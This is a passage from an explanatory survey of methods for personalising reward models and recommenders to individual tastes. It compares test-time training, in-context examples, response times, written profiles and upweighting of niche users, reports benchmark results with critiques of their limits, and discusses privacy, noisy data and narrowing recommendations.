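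Even with the new method, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this may be luck. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each user had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. But accuracy was also much lower for the worst-served summary annotators under the earlier methods, and luck is a less likely explanation there because each annotator had far more test comparisons. The new method's extra weight for badly predicted people raised the worst tenth's accuracy by less than one point.

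### Training at test time

Another approach changes some of the reward model's parameters each time it scores answers for a person. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, represent each answer by a list of internal activations k. For every past comparison, with k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one, they make a small update to one of the model's weight matrices. In a single layer, the updates change the score of a new answer by

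c × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

where k belongs to the new answer and c sets the strength. Each past choice raises the scores of similar answers, and each past rejection lowers them. The personal correction is therefore a weighted vote of the person's own comparisons, much like the predictions of a kernel method. It can fit a narrow peak only if the activations of answers on the peak differ enough from those nearby.

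Wang and colleagues used three datasets of simulated users, and included Cai and colleagues' method for comparison. The results below for simulated users come from a reward model with half a billion parameters:

| Dataset | Users | Shared model | Meta-learned start | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Simulated | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | Simulated | 58.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
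| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| PRISM | Real | 64.4% | 64.9% | not tested |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 67.8% | 68.8% | not tested |

Starting from a meta-learned model raises scores by almost 20 points on UF-P-2, but by about one point or less on data from real people. On UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, the shared model is no better than guessing, so a personal model can improve on it a lot. Real people agree on many comparisons, and a shared model already predicts those, so a personal model has less to add.

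The way researchers build simulated users also favours these methods. The two UF-P datasets define users by which qualities of an answer they care about, and PersonalLLM defines them as combinations of existing reward models. Each simulated person is therefore close to a weighted mixture of a few common factors, as methods with personal weights assume. The tests show that the methods can find such weights from a few examples, but they don't show that real tastes have this form.

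Barreto and colleagues came somewhat closer to real people by using eight to ten existing reward models, which had learned from human choices, as the raters. After 50 comparisons from a new "rater", their method matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But each reward model is an average over many people, and the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

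### Examples in the prompt

The simplest way to personalise a language model is to put a person's past choices in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Barreto and colleagues gave two leading models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten comparisons from an artificial rater. Both predicted the rater's other choices no better than chance. Ten comparisons may not be enough to show that someone dislikes adverbs, and newer models might do better.

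Wang and colleagues tested whether small reward models use the choices in their prompts. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, so that the examples showed the opposite tastes. The models changed only 14% of the predictions that had been right before the swap, compared with 78% when they used test-time training.

The models did use the examples, since including them raised accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising questions a user had asked before. These models had at most about a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

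Prompts also work less well for people unlike those in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained GPT-2 to predict the choices of artificial people from two groups. It was right 92.5% of the time for new people from the same groups and 69.4% of the time for people from a third group. They also proved that a simplified transformer can still make errors even with unlimited examples. The cause is again the S-shaped choice curve. The transformer learns a correction for it that works on average for the people it trained on but can be wrong for someone else.

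Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because people decide faster when they prefer one option strongly. In a standard model of decision times,

strength of preference = average choice / (2 × average time)

where a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Preferences of 4 and 40 lead to almost the same choices, but the average times, in the model's units, are 0.12 and 0.0125.

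Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the third group from 69.4% to 87.5%. In a test with 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy for new people with 16 examples was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The method averages the times of several people with the same taste, but someone with a rare taste may have no such group. For long chatbot answers, differences in reading time might also hide differences in how strongly people feel.

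### What readers choose and what they say they like

A person could also tell the model what they like. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each person pick the text they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. Three people judged each set of pairs. Their average agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so literary taste does differ between readers.

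Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of their pairs. These personal models correctly predicted 75.8% of the reader's remaining choices. When trained on 15 pairs, they predicted about 70%. A collective model, which predicted the majority verdict of the three readers, was right 67.7% of the time.

The eight-point difference is weak evidence that personal models are better. The tasks differ, since the personal models predict a reader's own choices and the collective models predict a vote. Chung and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best test accuracy. Each personal test had only ten pairs, while each collective test had about 200. If two independent versions each have a true accuracy of 65%, the better of their two scores will average about 73% on ten pairs but only 67% on 200. Successive versions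 of one model are not independent, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it favours the personal models.

Logistic regression models trained on one reader, without this selection, correctly predicted about 62% of individual choices, as did the best model trained on all the readers together with their survey answers as an input.

The survey helped only a little. The OpenAI model o4-mini predicted 61.4% of choices from the survey and demographic details alone. Adding five of the reader's own choices to the prompt lowered this to 59.2%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed what matters in short extracts, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that what people say they like may conflict with what they choose.

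Chung and colleagues used a language model to describe the extracts by 13 qualities, such as suspense and vivid imagery, and grouped readers by how much each quality seemed to affect their choices. Most readers had mild tastes, and the largest group, with 21 readers, had no very strong preferences. One reader formed a group alone because of an exceptionally strong liking for dialogue. Personal weights can describe this taste because dialogue is one of the 13 qualities. If it were not, the analysis could have missed it completely.

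### When a description helps

Criteria written for a particular question can be much more useful than a general survey. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The same model then picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time without any information about the user, and 98% to 99% of the time with the user's profile and criteria.

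The lower figures were the best of any model tested, but they do not measure how well models personalise, because the models did not know whose question it was. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with general good sense. Human raters also found the chosen answers more helpful, scoring them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones, so a general sense of quality was enough to pick many of the right answers.

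Larger models were not reliably better on this test. The 20-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion version on all three groups of topics, for example 67% against 75% on society and culture. But the 7-billion version did much better than the 1.8-billion one. The models had no information about the user, so these results are weak evidence about whether size helps a model learn a person's taste.

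A further test with trained reward models does include user profiles, with mixed results. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored 68% to 69% when it used a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only 60% to 62% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A method that summarises each user in a vector did better with the larger model, scoring 63% to 71% compared with 56% to 57% for the smaller one. In this size range, the training method mattered at least as much as model size.

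A user's profile helps only if the model can tell how it relates to the question. When Ma and colleagues put ten of a user's earlier questions in the prompt of an ordinary reward model, accuracy fell. They trained a separate model to predict the user's likely criteria for the new question from the earlier ones. Adding these predicted criteria to the prompt restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level, but it remained well below the accuracy with the user's actual criteria.

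### Learning more from active people with niche tastes

A model can also learn about an unusual taste from other people's data. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) studied data on the places people visited and the businesses and books they reviewed. They define "power-niche" users as people who are more active than the median user and whose items are less popular on average than the median user's. These people made up 23% to 26% of users and supplied 39% to 45% of the data. Shuffling the data while keeping each person's activity and each item's popularity the same produced fewer power-niche users.

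To measure how useful these people's data are, Liu and colleagues trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, then retrained it with extra users of one type. They tested both versions on the original fifth. Adding power-niche users improved overall accuracy most on all three datasets. For people with niche tastes, it helped most on two datasets and second most on the third, with gains of up to 10%.

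Active people help partly because they supply more data. In the visit data, a power-niche user had about four times as many records as a less active niche user, but only about 12% more than an active user with mainstream tastes. Quantity alone therefore probably doesn't explain the power-niche users' advantage over the active mainstream users. Someone who has tried many obscure things can also show a model which of them go together. If one such person loves the genres at 2 and 8, that is a reason for a model to recommend the second to a listener who has only rated the first.

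Liu and colleagues give active people who choose less popular items more influence in BPR training. They weight each person by activity^α and each chosen item by popularity^(−β). With both exponents at 0.5, a person with 400 records gets twice the weight of someone with 100. A record of an item with 100 users counts ten times as much as a record of an item with 10,000.

For matrix factorisation, these weights raised recall in the top 20 recommendations by 20% on average and by 23% for niche users. For LightGCN, a stronger model that also uses the links between people and items, recall rose by only 1.2%. With matrix factorisation, weighting items by popularity alone did just as well on the visit data and slightly better on business reviews, so the activity weights added nothing. The activity weights helped most clearly with LightGCN on business reviews, where recall was 6.41% with both weights,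 6.30% with item weights alone and 6.20% with neither.

### Tastes outside the common factors

Most of these methods treat a person as a combination of a few factors that many people share. The features themselves can be as narrow as the data allow, so songs at 2 and 3 can get very different scores. But the scores of two people, h and g, can differ only as much as their weights do:

|r_h(y) − r_g(y)| ≤ ‖w_h − w_g‖ × ‖φ(y)‖

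This is a Lipschitz bound across people instead of items. It replaces the assumption that similar songs get similar scores with the assumption that people with similar weights like similar things.

The new assumption is very useful for a listener whose two genres are already in the model. The model may need only a few comparisons to learn her weights, even if her peaks are extremely narrow. But suppose the only features are the bells at 2 and 8, and another listener loves a small genre at 5. Both features are almost zero there, so weights of ordinary size give that genre a score of almost zero. To represent this taste, the model needs a new feature, which it can learn only from many ratings by this listener or from ratings by other people who share the taste.

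In tests so far, a few shared reward functions have been enough. Cai and colleagues found no further gain from using more than two, and the accuracy of *MiCRo* was fairly stable as the number grew. This could mean that most differences between people are simple. It could also mean that a few comparisons per person are too few to reveal complex differences, or that the people who need another function are too few to noticeably change the average accuracy.

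A description in words can help because a language model has learned far more concepts than a typical reward model has features. If someone writes that they love songs with seven beats to the bar, the model may be able to recognise such songs without any ratings. The listener who loves two genres because of two old friends can at least name the genres. But the description has to be specific, and many people cannot say exactly what they like.

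### Privacy, noise and narrower choices

Personal models need personal data, and unusual tastes can identify people. Suppose a service has a million listeners, and 1% love each of three small genres, independently of the others. About 100 people love any given two of the genres, and about one loves all three. Written profiles and response times reveal more. Barreto and colleagues note that a central system could learn the shared features while smaller computers learn each person's weights. A person's comparisons could then stay on their own device, though the service might still infer their tastes from what they play. Feldman's results suggest that stronger privacy methods would harm people with rare tastes most.

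A model that can learn a rare taste from a few examples can also learn a false one from a few recording errors. Suppose the listener rates 50 songs she doesn't like, spread at random along the line from 0 to 10, and five of them (10%) are wrongly recorded as likes. If each false like could create a new interest, her recommendations would fill with songs she dislikes. Requiring two likes within half a unit of each other before adding an interest helps, but on average about one pair of the false likes will be that close.

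Personalisation can also narrow what people encounter. If a service has learned that the listener loves songs near 2 and plays her nothing else, it will never detect her second peak, at 8. If it instead picked one song in ten at random from the whole line, it would take about 85 recommendations on average to play her a song from that peak, which covers about 12% of the line. In a space with three dimensions, it would take more than 10,000.
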